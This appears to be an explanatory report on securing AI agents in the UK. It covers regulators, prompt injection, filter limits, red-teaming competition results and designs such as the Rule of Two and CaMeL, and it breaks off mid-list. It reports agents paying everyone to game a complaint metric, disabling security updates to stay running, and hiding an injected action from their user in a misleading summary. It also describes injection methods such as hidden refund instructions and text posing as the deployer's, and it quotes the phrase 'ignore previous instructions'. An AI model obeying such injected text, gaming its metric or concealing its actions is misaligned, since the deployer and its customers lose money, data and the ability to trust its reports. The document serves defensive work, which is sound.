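# Defence in depth for AI agents in UK organisations, and the rules that apply

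## AI agents, defence in depth and the UK's regulators

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal by choosing steps and acting through tools such as email, databases or payments. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, an agent can look up a customer's order, work out that a refund is due and send the money. Organisations across the UK are putting agents into everyday use, which creates a security problem because an agent may make a wrong payment or leak a record if someone manipulates it or it makes a mistake.

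No single safeguard reliably prevents an AI agent from causing harm. Security bodies therefore advise defence in depth, which means using several overlapping controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. Much of this work falls to the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent into use, whether it built or bought it. The UK has no general AI Act, so the deployer's legal duties come from several regimes.

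### The parts of an agent

Security agencies in five countries, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described the parts of an agent in guidance they co-wrote, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. An agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. It also has external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows.

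A UK retailer might use an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The retailer rents the model from an AI company and writes the instructions, which set out the refund policy and the tone of replies. The tools are ordinary programs that the model can call to search the order database, issue refunds or send email. Memory holds notes from earlier cases, such as a record that a customer has already claimed twice this year. Credentials are the keys and passwords the agent uses to log in to the order database and the payment service. They determine what the agent can do, regardless of its instructions.

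These parts work together in a loop. For example, a customer emails a retailer to say that a kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software puts the retailer's instructions, the email and any notes from memory into one block of text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to search for the customer's order. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result, a £35 kettle delivered on Tuesday, to the block. The model then outputs a request to refund £35, which the software sends to the payment service. Once the payment service confirms the refund, the model drafts a reply to the customer and the loop ends.

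The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) uses this loop to distinguish agents from assistants. Four UK regulators coordinate their work on digital markets through the DRCF, or Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Under its definition, an assistant that retrieves live information becomes an agent only when it uses that information to plan and carry out a task of several steps. The definition also covers agents that contain no language model, such as recommender systems. The security agencies concentrate on agents built around a language model, which are the ones open to prompt injection.

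Prompt injection is text placed in something a model reads, such as an email, web page or file, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. It works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and a stranger's words in the same block of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A fraudster might write to the retailer about a cracked kettle and add an instruction, in white text on a white background, to refund the customer's last twenty purchases to a different account. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that leads an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways past the filters meant to catch such text.

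An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent whose task is to keep a system running as much as possible, and which disables security updates because they require a restart. Similarly, if the retailer judges its refund agent by how many complaints it closes in a day, the agent could score well by paying everyone who writes in.

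The model only outputs text that names a tool and an amount, and other software makes the payment. Between the two, the retailer can place a deterministic control, meaning a rule that ordinary software enforces in the same way whatever the model outputs. For example, the software can block any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. Putting the same rule in the model's instructions is weaker, because a persuasive email may override it.

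In March 2026 the DRCF said that most agents then in use needed close supervision and handled only tasks with a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. By October the government was more worried. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, the minister for AI warned that wider use and less human oversight were raising the risk of serious incidents (Narayan, 2026). The security agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The refund agent does not fit easily within that advice, because it routinely spends money and reads personal data. A retailer that uses one anyway depends heavily on the controls around the model.

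### Defence in depth and its arithmetic

Defence in depth is much older than AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list it among the established security principles that organisations should apply to agents, along with identity and access controls, continuous monitoring and incident response plans. They argue against treating AI security as a separate discipline, since agents are software that runs on the same networks as other systems and faces many of the same threats.

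A layer is one control, or a group of controls that would fail together. Grouping them this way matters because of how miss rates combine. Suppose the refund agent has three layers, and each misses 10% of attacks when the retailer tests it alone. If the layers fail independently, an attack that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Of 10,000 malicious emails, the first layer misses 1,000, the second misses 100 of those, and the third misses 10 of those 100.

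Now suppose that 5% of attacks beat all three layers, perhaps because they use a disguise that none of the layers can detect. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. The first again lets through 1,000 emails, including the 500 that beat all three layers. The second stops most of the other 500 and lets through about 526 in total. The third lets through about 501. Roughly 5% of the attacks succeed, fifty times as many as before, although each layer's test score is the same.

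In symbols, let *s* be the share of attacks that defeats every layer, and *q* the rate at which each layer misses the rest (about 5.3% in this example, which brings each layer's overall miss rate to 10%). The share that gets through *n* layers is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ

Extra layers of the same kind shrink the second term towards zero but don't change *s*. A fourth such layer would cut the successes from 10 to 1 if all the layers failed independently, but only from 501 to 500 with the shared weakness. A fourth layer whose failures were unrelated to the others', and which therefore stopped 90% of whatever reached it, would cut them from 501 to about 50. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons, and a deployer can find out whether they do only by testing them together.

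These percentages are illustrative, and a real attacker would send each email more than once. Even with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The table sets out the main layers as they might apply to the refund agent.

| Layer | What it does for the refund agent | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
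| Model safeguards (protections that the developer trains into a model or supplies with it) | The model refuses a request to pay out on every open order | Wording unlike anything in the model's safety training |
| Input and output checks | A classifier scans emails for hidden instructions, and replies for other customers' data | Unfamiliar wording again, especially if the classifier is itself a language model |
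| Agent design | The component that reads emails has no means of calling the refund tool | A route from email to refund that the designers overlooked |
| Identity and permissions | The agent has its own account, which can refund only to the original card and only up to £100 | Access that staff set too broadly; stolen keys |
| Human approval | A member of staff approves any larger refund | Approval by habit; a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary |
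| Sandbox (a restricted environment that limits the files, networks and systems an agent can reach) | The agent can connect to the order, payment and email services and nothing else | Misuse of a connection that the sandbox allows |
| Monitoring | An alert goes out when refunds per hour rise well above normal | Misuse that looks like normal work in the logs |
| Shutdown | Staff revoke the agent's keys and cancel queued refunds | Late discovery, after the money has gone |

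The right-hand column gives a rough idea of which layers would fail together. The first two may well do so, because a classifier built on a language model can fail on the same phrasing as the agent it protects. The overlap is probably larger if the retailer buys both from one supplier. The payment software that enforces the £100 limit never processes the email, so the email's wording cannot affect how it applies the limit. The limit can fail in other ways, such as when an administrator sets it at £10,000 by mistake, but the email does not make that mistake more likely.

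Deployers can arrange human review of an agent's actions in different ways. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action first; with a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene; with a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the action. Even the strictest arrangement may share a weakness with the model. If the employee sees only the agent's account of why the refund is due, an email that misled the agent can also mislead the employee. Showing the employee the original email and the order record makes the check more independent.

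Layers of defence can also fail together for reasons unrelated to language models. In a hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all of the agent's access, then alters contracts and approves payments. The careless grant of access defeats both access controls and monitoring, which raises no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions.

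Another of their scenarios resembles the refund agent. An organisation's support agent sorts customers' queries and retrieves account details, and the organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its access. An attacker compromises the component. The support agent checked its authorisations at start-up and still relies on those results, so the attacker can use sensitive account functions. The support agent is also poorly separated from the agents that handle billing and refunds, and the attacker moves on to those. Checking authorisation at each request would have blocked the attacker's use of the account functions, and a firmer boundary between the systems would have blocked the move to billing and refunds. The two controls fail for different reasons, so the organisation would have had good reason to use both.

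Some layers make an attack less likely to succeed, while others limit what a successful one can do. The second group reduces the blast radius, which is everything an agent could affect if it malfunctioned or an attacker took control of it. The usual way to do this is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs. If the refund agent can pay only the card that bought the goods, and never more than their price, a fraudster who controls it completely still cannot send money to a new account. The retailer may lose money on refunds it did not owe, but it can set an upper limit on the loss without knowing how often its filters fail.

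### Who does what

Some UK public bodies enforce legally binding duties on deployers, some issue guidance, and several do both. Guidance sets out how a body thinks organisations can meet their duties, or what it considers good practice. A deployer needs to know whether the document it is reading sets out binding duties or guidance.

POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, describes the NCSC as leading the UK's defence against cyber threats from states, criminals, activists and insiders. The NCSC's advice on agents does not by itself legally bind private companies, but according to the DRCF, the ICO, the FCA and Ofcom draw on NCSC guidance when they place cybersecurity requirements on firms. A retailer that ignores the advice may later find it harder to persuade a regulator that its security was adequate.

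The AI Security Institute is a government research body with more than 100 technical specialists, who test the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models, in some cases before release. Narayan described weeks of work with AI companies and the US government to keep that early access. The institute also studies model safeguards, but it does not inspect or license a retailer's refund agent. With the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, it is helping to plan how government should respond when agents cause serious harm. That plan was at an early stage in October 2026.

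Enforcement belongs to the regulators:

- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, including the rules on security and on automated decision-making, which in UK data protection law means a decision taken with no meaningful human involvement.
- The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law across the economy.
- The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets. Its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, already applies when a firm uses an agent.
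- The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms.
- Ofcom regulates telecoms, broadcasting and online safety.

All of these except the PRA belong to the DRCF, which uses a retail assistant to show how one agent can raise concerns for all four of its members. The refund agent usually involves fewer of them. The ICO has an interest from the first email because names, addresses and order histories are personal data. The CMA has an interest because an agent that refuses customers refunds they are legally owed may put the retailer in breach of consumer law. The FCA is involved if the retailer also carries on a regulated financial activity, such as some kinds of lending, and Ofcom is involved if the retailer runs a service that Ofcom regulates, such as a marketplace where users post their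 own listings. The PRA would have no direct role unless the deployer were a bank, an insurer or a similar firm.

The four members agree that existing regimes apply to AI agents, and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for obeying the law. They said this in a discussion paper that is expressly not policy, so it creates no new duties. Organisations' duties come from the statutes and rules that each regulator already enforces.

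### The sector-based approach and the missing AI bill

The Conservative government chose this division of labour in 2023. Its white paper that March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply in their own fields, and proposed no general AI law or new AI regulator. The principles covered safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. They had no statutory force. The argument for this approach was that the risk depends mostly on how AI is used. The same model might summarise meeting notes in one company and pay refunds in another, and a regulator that knows the field can judge what each use requires. The European Union instead passed a single law, the AI Act, which sets obligations according to the risk an AI system poses.

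Labour came to power in July 2024 with a narrower plan for legislation. Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* that the new government intended to place requirements on those developing "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Such a law would have applied to a handful of AI companies and affected a retailer using one of their models only indirectly. No bill followed, and the King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the new parliamentary session, did not mention one, as DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) and IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* noted. The government instead spread AI measures across other bills. One of them, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would create powers to let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled environments.

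Critics of this approach in Parliament have become more insistent. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that many regulators share responsibility but no single body coordinates them, which leaves some people with no redress when AI harms them. It also objected that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to identify the risks. In UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for legislation covering the whole AI supply chain and a single AI regulator with powers to enforce it.

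The committee's findings are compatible with the regulators' claim that existing law already covers agents. Every act of the refund agent may fall under some statute, but a customer it treats badly still has to work out which regulator to approach, and the retailer still has to answer for a model it cannot inspect. The regulators' position is more convincing on whether the law applies than on whether people can readily use it.

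As of early December 2026, the government has not introduced a general AI bill and does not intend to do so soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that ministers want international agreement on safeguards before they introduce dedicated domestic legislation, and that they hope to reach it through the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. Two days earlier, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said such an agreement should include human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. Most of this concerns the companies that build advanced models.

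Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and is more relevant to the deployer. It tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and managed IT providers. In October Narayan had said that the government was considering how to strengthen the regime against "loss of control risks" from AI as well as AI-enabled cyber attacks. Ordinary retail is not on the list of essential services, but the new rules may well cover the company that runs a retailer's IT systems.

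## Prompt injection and the limits of filters, 2022 to 2025

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when companies were starting to build products on large language models. In a direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as a customer might in a chat window. In an indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the model and plants text in something the system will later process. Agents are especially exposed to indirect injection because much of their work is processing material from strangers.

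The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old database attack that developers now know how to prevent. In December 2025 David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous, because people who know the older attack tend to expect the same kind of fix.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

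SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. A retailer's website might build each query by joining the words "find the order numbered" to whatever a customer types in a box for order numbers. A customer who types 4417 sees order 4417. If an attacker types a number followed by a fragment of SQL, the database receives one string, runs the fragment as part of the command, and may return every customer's order.

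Developers prevent this with a parameterised query. The site sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the typed text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it can only compare the typed text with order numbers. The attacker's fragment matches none of them. This works for any input, so developers don't have to guess what attackers will type.

A language model has no such gap. Software splits the whole prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model calculates a probability for each token that might come next:

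P(next token | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

In the refund agent's prompt, the retailer's policy might take up tokens 1 to 400 and the customer's email tokens 401 to 600. The model processes all 600 in the same calculation. Developers can mark where the email begins, but the markers are also tokens, so they shift the probabilities of the model's output without separating the email from the policy. If the email contains an instruction to refund twenty purchases, that instruction can make the model more likely to output a refund request, and nothing in the model guarantees that it won't.

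David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that a less privileged attacker tricks into acting on the attacker's behalf. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that they cannot fix it in a language model, and that there is a good chance they will never eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection.

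The resulting advice is to reduce both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. Deployers should assume that an attacker who controls the text an agent reads may be able to use every tool the agent has, and should put deterministic controls around those tools. While a model is processing a stranger's email, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. In 2025 researchers began to publish agent designs that follow this approach and do not depend on detecting the attack. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. The NCSC returned to the theme in August 2026, when it warned against relying on model safeguards.

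David C also draws a lesson from SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Organisations now adding language models to most of their software could repeat the mistake, and they would have no equivalent of the parameterised query to adopt afterwards.

### How the filters work

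Developers responded to prompt injection by training models to resist it, marking untrusted text and adding classifiers. David C describes all of these as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

In training, the developer ranks instructions by source. The deployer's instructions usually outrank the user's, and text that arrives through a tool has no authority. The developer then assembles examples in which the sources conflict, such as an email that tells an assistant to forward private messages, and adjusts the model so that ignoring the email becomes the more likely response. Because the model learns this tendency from examples, it can fail on text unlike any of them.

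The agent's software marks untrusted text when it assembles the prompt. The simplest method is to put the email between tags and tell the model that nothing between them is an instruction. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. One version inserts a special character between the words so that the whole text is marked. Marking makes injection harder, according to David C, but it works only to the extent that the model follows the marks.

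A classifier is a separate model that scores text for signs of an attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the AI company's tests on the model, which it released in September. The card describes classifiers at two points. Input probes check what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it. An action classifier then checks the tool calls the model requests and blocks those that look dangerous, such as an unusual refund.

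Someone has to set the threshold score at which a classifier blocks an email. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 10,000 daily emails are attacks, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate emails. It would flag 9 attacks and about 100 legitimate emails. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but also delay more customers.

A cruder filter blocks known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C advises caution with such lists because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

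### Tests in 2024 and 2025

The benchmark *AgentDojo* (2024) gave researchers a common way to measure these defences, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and files, a bank account, a travel booking service and a team chat on Slack. Each test case pairs an ordinary task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as copying the user's calendar to an outside server.

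The benchmark places the planted text in realistic content, where a stranger could have put it. Ordinary software then checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal request, to test whether it can do the task at all. Without that check, an agent unable to make a bank transfer would look secure.

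*AgentDojo* acknowledges that the attacks and defences it tested were relatively simple. A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date quickly, because developers improve their models against known methods while attackers move on to new ones.

In spring 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored a red-teaming competition, in which people attacked AI agents to find their weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Over a month, almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The agents operated in 44 simulated deployments with written policies, and an attack succeeded if the agent broke a policy, for instance by disclosing a patient's records to someone else. An automated judge scored the attempts, and experts from the institute were available to settle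 appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed repeatedly, and in every kind of misbehaviour the organisers targeted. Measured per user session, which could contain more than one attempt, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The gap was wider, at 4.2% against 36.8%, when the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, which is the closest match to a fraudulent refund.

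The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. A single attempt produced 20% to 60% of the targeted behaviours, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most agents had produced nearly all of them. These figures overstate the danger from a newly written attack, since the researchers had picked attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks that work on one model often work on others, particularly models from the same developer, which is a reason to buy the agent's model and its classifier from different suppliers. Larger and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Text disguised as new instructions from the deployer was among the most common successful attacks. Some form of it worked on every model, which shows the weakness of marking.

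Competitors could revise their attacks after each failure, as a real attacker might. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that most published defences failed against attackers who adapted in this way.

### Success rates in 2026

The security firm Gray Swan ran another competition with AI companies and the British and American government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In almost every scenario, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it in its final reply. One compromised assistant marked an urgent email about a contract deadline as read, then gave its user an ordinary-looking summary of the inbox.

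Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. Participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. A fraudster writing to a retailer would usually have neither advantage. But participants had only one turn to persuade the agent, while a fraudster could send several messages.

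More recent figures are lower for some models. Gray Swan tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks drawn from its competitions, and Anthropic reported success rates of 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The most resistant model from another developer had a success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most had rates between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that attacks on GPT-5.6 had low success rates when typed into a chat and higher ones when they arrived through tools and outside content.

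The rate depends heavily on the test, as Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show. In the table, "filters" means input probes, except in the browser test, where it means both the probes and the action classifier.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Success per attempt without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker that Gray Swan trained on earlier Claude models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
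| Coding, stronger version of that attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Browsing the web, attacks first written against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |

Anthropic regards the stronger coding attacker as a stress test because Gray Swan trained it on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. It made 200 attempts at each scenario and, even with the filters on, succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. The 0% success rate for browsing comes from 1,100 attempts by attackers that had not adapted to the filters. If those attempts were independent, the true rate for attacks of the same kind could still be as high as about 0.3%.

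Changes to a benchmark can also affect a model's score. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September report gave 4.8% for the same model on a version with 670 more attacks, nine more scenarios and different handling of some requests.

The stronger coding test exposed a problem with combining safeguards, because one meant to prevent misuse had left the product more open to prompt injection. A classifier detects requests that might help with hacking and passes them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It diverted about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so a deployer who tested only the new model would have missed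 the problem.

Anthropic says an attack would have to defeat its input probes and its action classifier independently. Its coding results suggest that the probes and the model's own training are not independent. Against the stronger attacker, probes cut the success rate on Opus 5 by 80%, from 90.93% to 18.21%. On Claude Sonnet 5, which resisted far more of the attacks without probes, they cut it by only 19%, from 19.47% to 15.76%. If the two layers failed independently, the probes would have removed about the same share in both cases. The most likely explanation is that the attacks that could get past Sonnet 5 were mostly ones the probes also missed.

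These results describe the models of September 2026. Anthropic released a successor on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What a low rate means over many attempts

Anthropic's browser extension had an attack success rate of 1% in an earlier test against an adaptive attacker, which PYMNTS described as a "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". The reason is that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

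1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about 95% in 300. Sending the same email to a thousand agents with a 1% failure rate would compromise ten of them on average.

Real attempts are not fully independent. The table compares the formula with published measurements for three Claude models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and those for Opus 5 from Anthropic's September report.

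| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |

The formula's estimate is close for ten or fifteen attempts but much too high for a hundred or more. This is because some scenarios are far harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one. A deployer can't easily tell in advance how hard its own agent will be to attack. Success rates also vary widely between settings, which the average doesn't show. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a constrained coding environment, but the same attack often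 succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

An attacker who learns from failure could do better than the formula predicts. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants as a group did not run out of ideas or become much more efficient. But they could switch between models and scenarios, so the result is a poor guide to how one determined person would fare against one retailer.

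A deployer can limit the number of attempts as well as the success rate. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will probably need to refine an attack, and failed attempts may show up before one succeeds. If the refund agent's software suspends automatic refunds for a sender after two flagged emails, the fraudster has to keep finding new addresses. Anthropic notes that real attackers don't know the details of the system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

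### The case for keeping filters

Filters that an expert can beat may still stop most of the attacks a retailer receives. Many fraudsters will send a copied message once and give up, and a filter that catches known attacks is well suited to stopping them. Filters also force persistent attackers to make more attempts. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. If every attempt had the same chance, the average number needed for one success would rise from about 14 to 48. A £35 refund may not be worth that much effort, and the retailer would have more failed attempts to notice.

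Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, discussed an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood some 6,000 emailed attempts to make it reveal a secret. Willison wrote that the AI companies' training appeared to make these attacks much harder, but still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. Even if the 6,000 attempts had been independent and typical of what attackers can do, they would not rule out a true success rate of about one in 2,000.

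Willison's distinction matters in practice for the refund agent. The retailer can absorb a mistaken £35 refund, and filters may keep such losses rare enough to accept. But it cannot recover a list of customers' names and addresses once the agent has emailed it to a stranger, so it needs a control that still works when the filters miss the email.

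## Agent designs that limit what an attack can do, 2025

A developer can build an agent that does little harm even when filters miss a hostile email. The model may follow the planted instruction, but the software around it prevents it from carrying out the harmful part. Willison proposed one such design in April 2023, and researchers worked out several more in 2025 as evidence mounted against relying on detection. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) reports that in *The Attacker Moves Second*, participants in a competition defeated all 12 of the defences tested.

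### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Before choosing a design, a deployer can check whether an agent has a dangerous combination of abilities. In June, Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The refund agent has all three abilities because it searches the order database, reads strangers' emails and sends replies. An instruction hidden in an email could make it look up another customer's address and include it in a reply.

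External communication includes loading images and offering links, as well as sending email. Images and links can leak data because a web address ending in a customer's postcode passes the postcode to whoever runs the site.

Organisations can create the combination by accident when they connect tools from different suppliers. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The connector could read public bug reports, open private code and publish proposed changes, so anyone could file a bug report containing an instruction to publish private code. Suppliers usually fix such flaws in their own products by blocking the way data gets out, but they cannot do this for an organisation that combines tools itself.

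Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, built on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

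Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by paying a refund or deleting a record. The Rule of Two covers this, but the trifecta doesn't because it concerns only data theft. If the retailer limited the refund agent to a few fixed replies, that would largely stop data from leaving, but a fraudster could still make the agent pay out.

Under Meta's rule, the retailer has to remove one property or add supervision. It can't restrict the agent to trusted senders, because customers are strangers, and the agent can't check a claim without the order database. The practical choice is to restrict what the agent does, so that it reads the email, finds the order and prepares a refund for a member of staff to approve. Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions partway through a session. For example, an agent might search the web first, then lose the ability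 to communicate before it opens internal systems.

Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that it lets an agent both read untrusted text and change state, which could do harm even if the agent has no access to private data. For example, an agent that reads product reviews and edits the retailer's public web pages could publish whatever an attacker asks for in a review. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that it does not address agents' own mistakes or people who approve requests blindly.

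Both tests also leave out the size of the possible loss, so an agent that can refund £35 gets the same result as one that can refund £35,000. The limit to one session is another weakness if the agent has a memory, because a note saved from a hostile email can bring the attacker's text into a later session.

### Six design patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and designing them so that untrusted text an agent has read cannot trigger a consequential action. Their six design patterns apply this principle with varying strictness, and most make the agent less useful.

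The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model matches a request to an entry on a fixed menu, and ordinary software then carries out that entry without returning the result to the model. For an email about a cracked kettle, the model might choose "open a damage claim". Hostile text can at worst make it choose the wrong entry, so the retailer has to keep dangerous entries off the menu. Developers must also foresee every kind of request. In a case study of a furniture retailer's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this design would block a legitimate request unlike any on its list.

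Context minimisation protects against hostile customers by deleting their messages once the agent has used them. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a new car and adds text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software removes the customer's message, and the model writes its answer from the query's results. The answer cannot include the fraudulent discount, but it also cannot respond to anything else the customer said.

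With plan-then-execute, the model lists its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, and the software allows only those calls. An assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would plan one calendar search and one email. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a second email, though it can change what the first one contains. The agent cannot change the plan if it finds something unexpected. Even a harmless-looking plan can be dangerous if its tools are powerful. For example, an agent allowed to find and move files could move confidential ones to a public drive.

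Map-reduce splits a job into pieces so that one hostile document cannot affect how the agent handles the others. For example, if the job is to collect a month's invoices, a separate model without tools reads each file and answers only yes or no, and another component emails the matching files to the accounts department. The most an attack hidden in a file can do is cause that file to be counted as an invoice. The pattern suits jobs that divide into independent pieces with short, fixed answers.

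The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and calls tools without ever reading untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text and puts its answer in a named slot. The privileged model can have ordinary software use the slot's contents, for instance as the address for an email, without reading them itself. Code-then-execute extends this by having the privileged model write its plan as a program, which can contain loops and conditions.

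Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers to combine patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough. They also recommend sandboxing, tight permissions and user confirmation for every agent.

### How CaMeL works

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a code-then-execute system from Google DeepMind. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw in the dual LLM pattern that CaMeL corrects. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. The privileged model plans correctly and never reads the notes. But an attacker who has tampered with the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the assistant sends the document there.

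CaMeL prevents this by tracking where each value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a paper on a successor, describe its parts, which work together as follows:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It knows what tools are available but never sees what they return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
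3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and answers in a set format, such as an email address.
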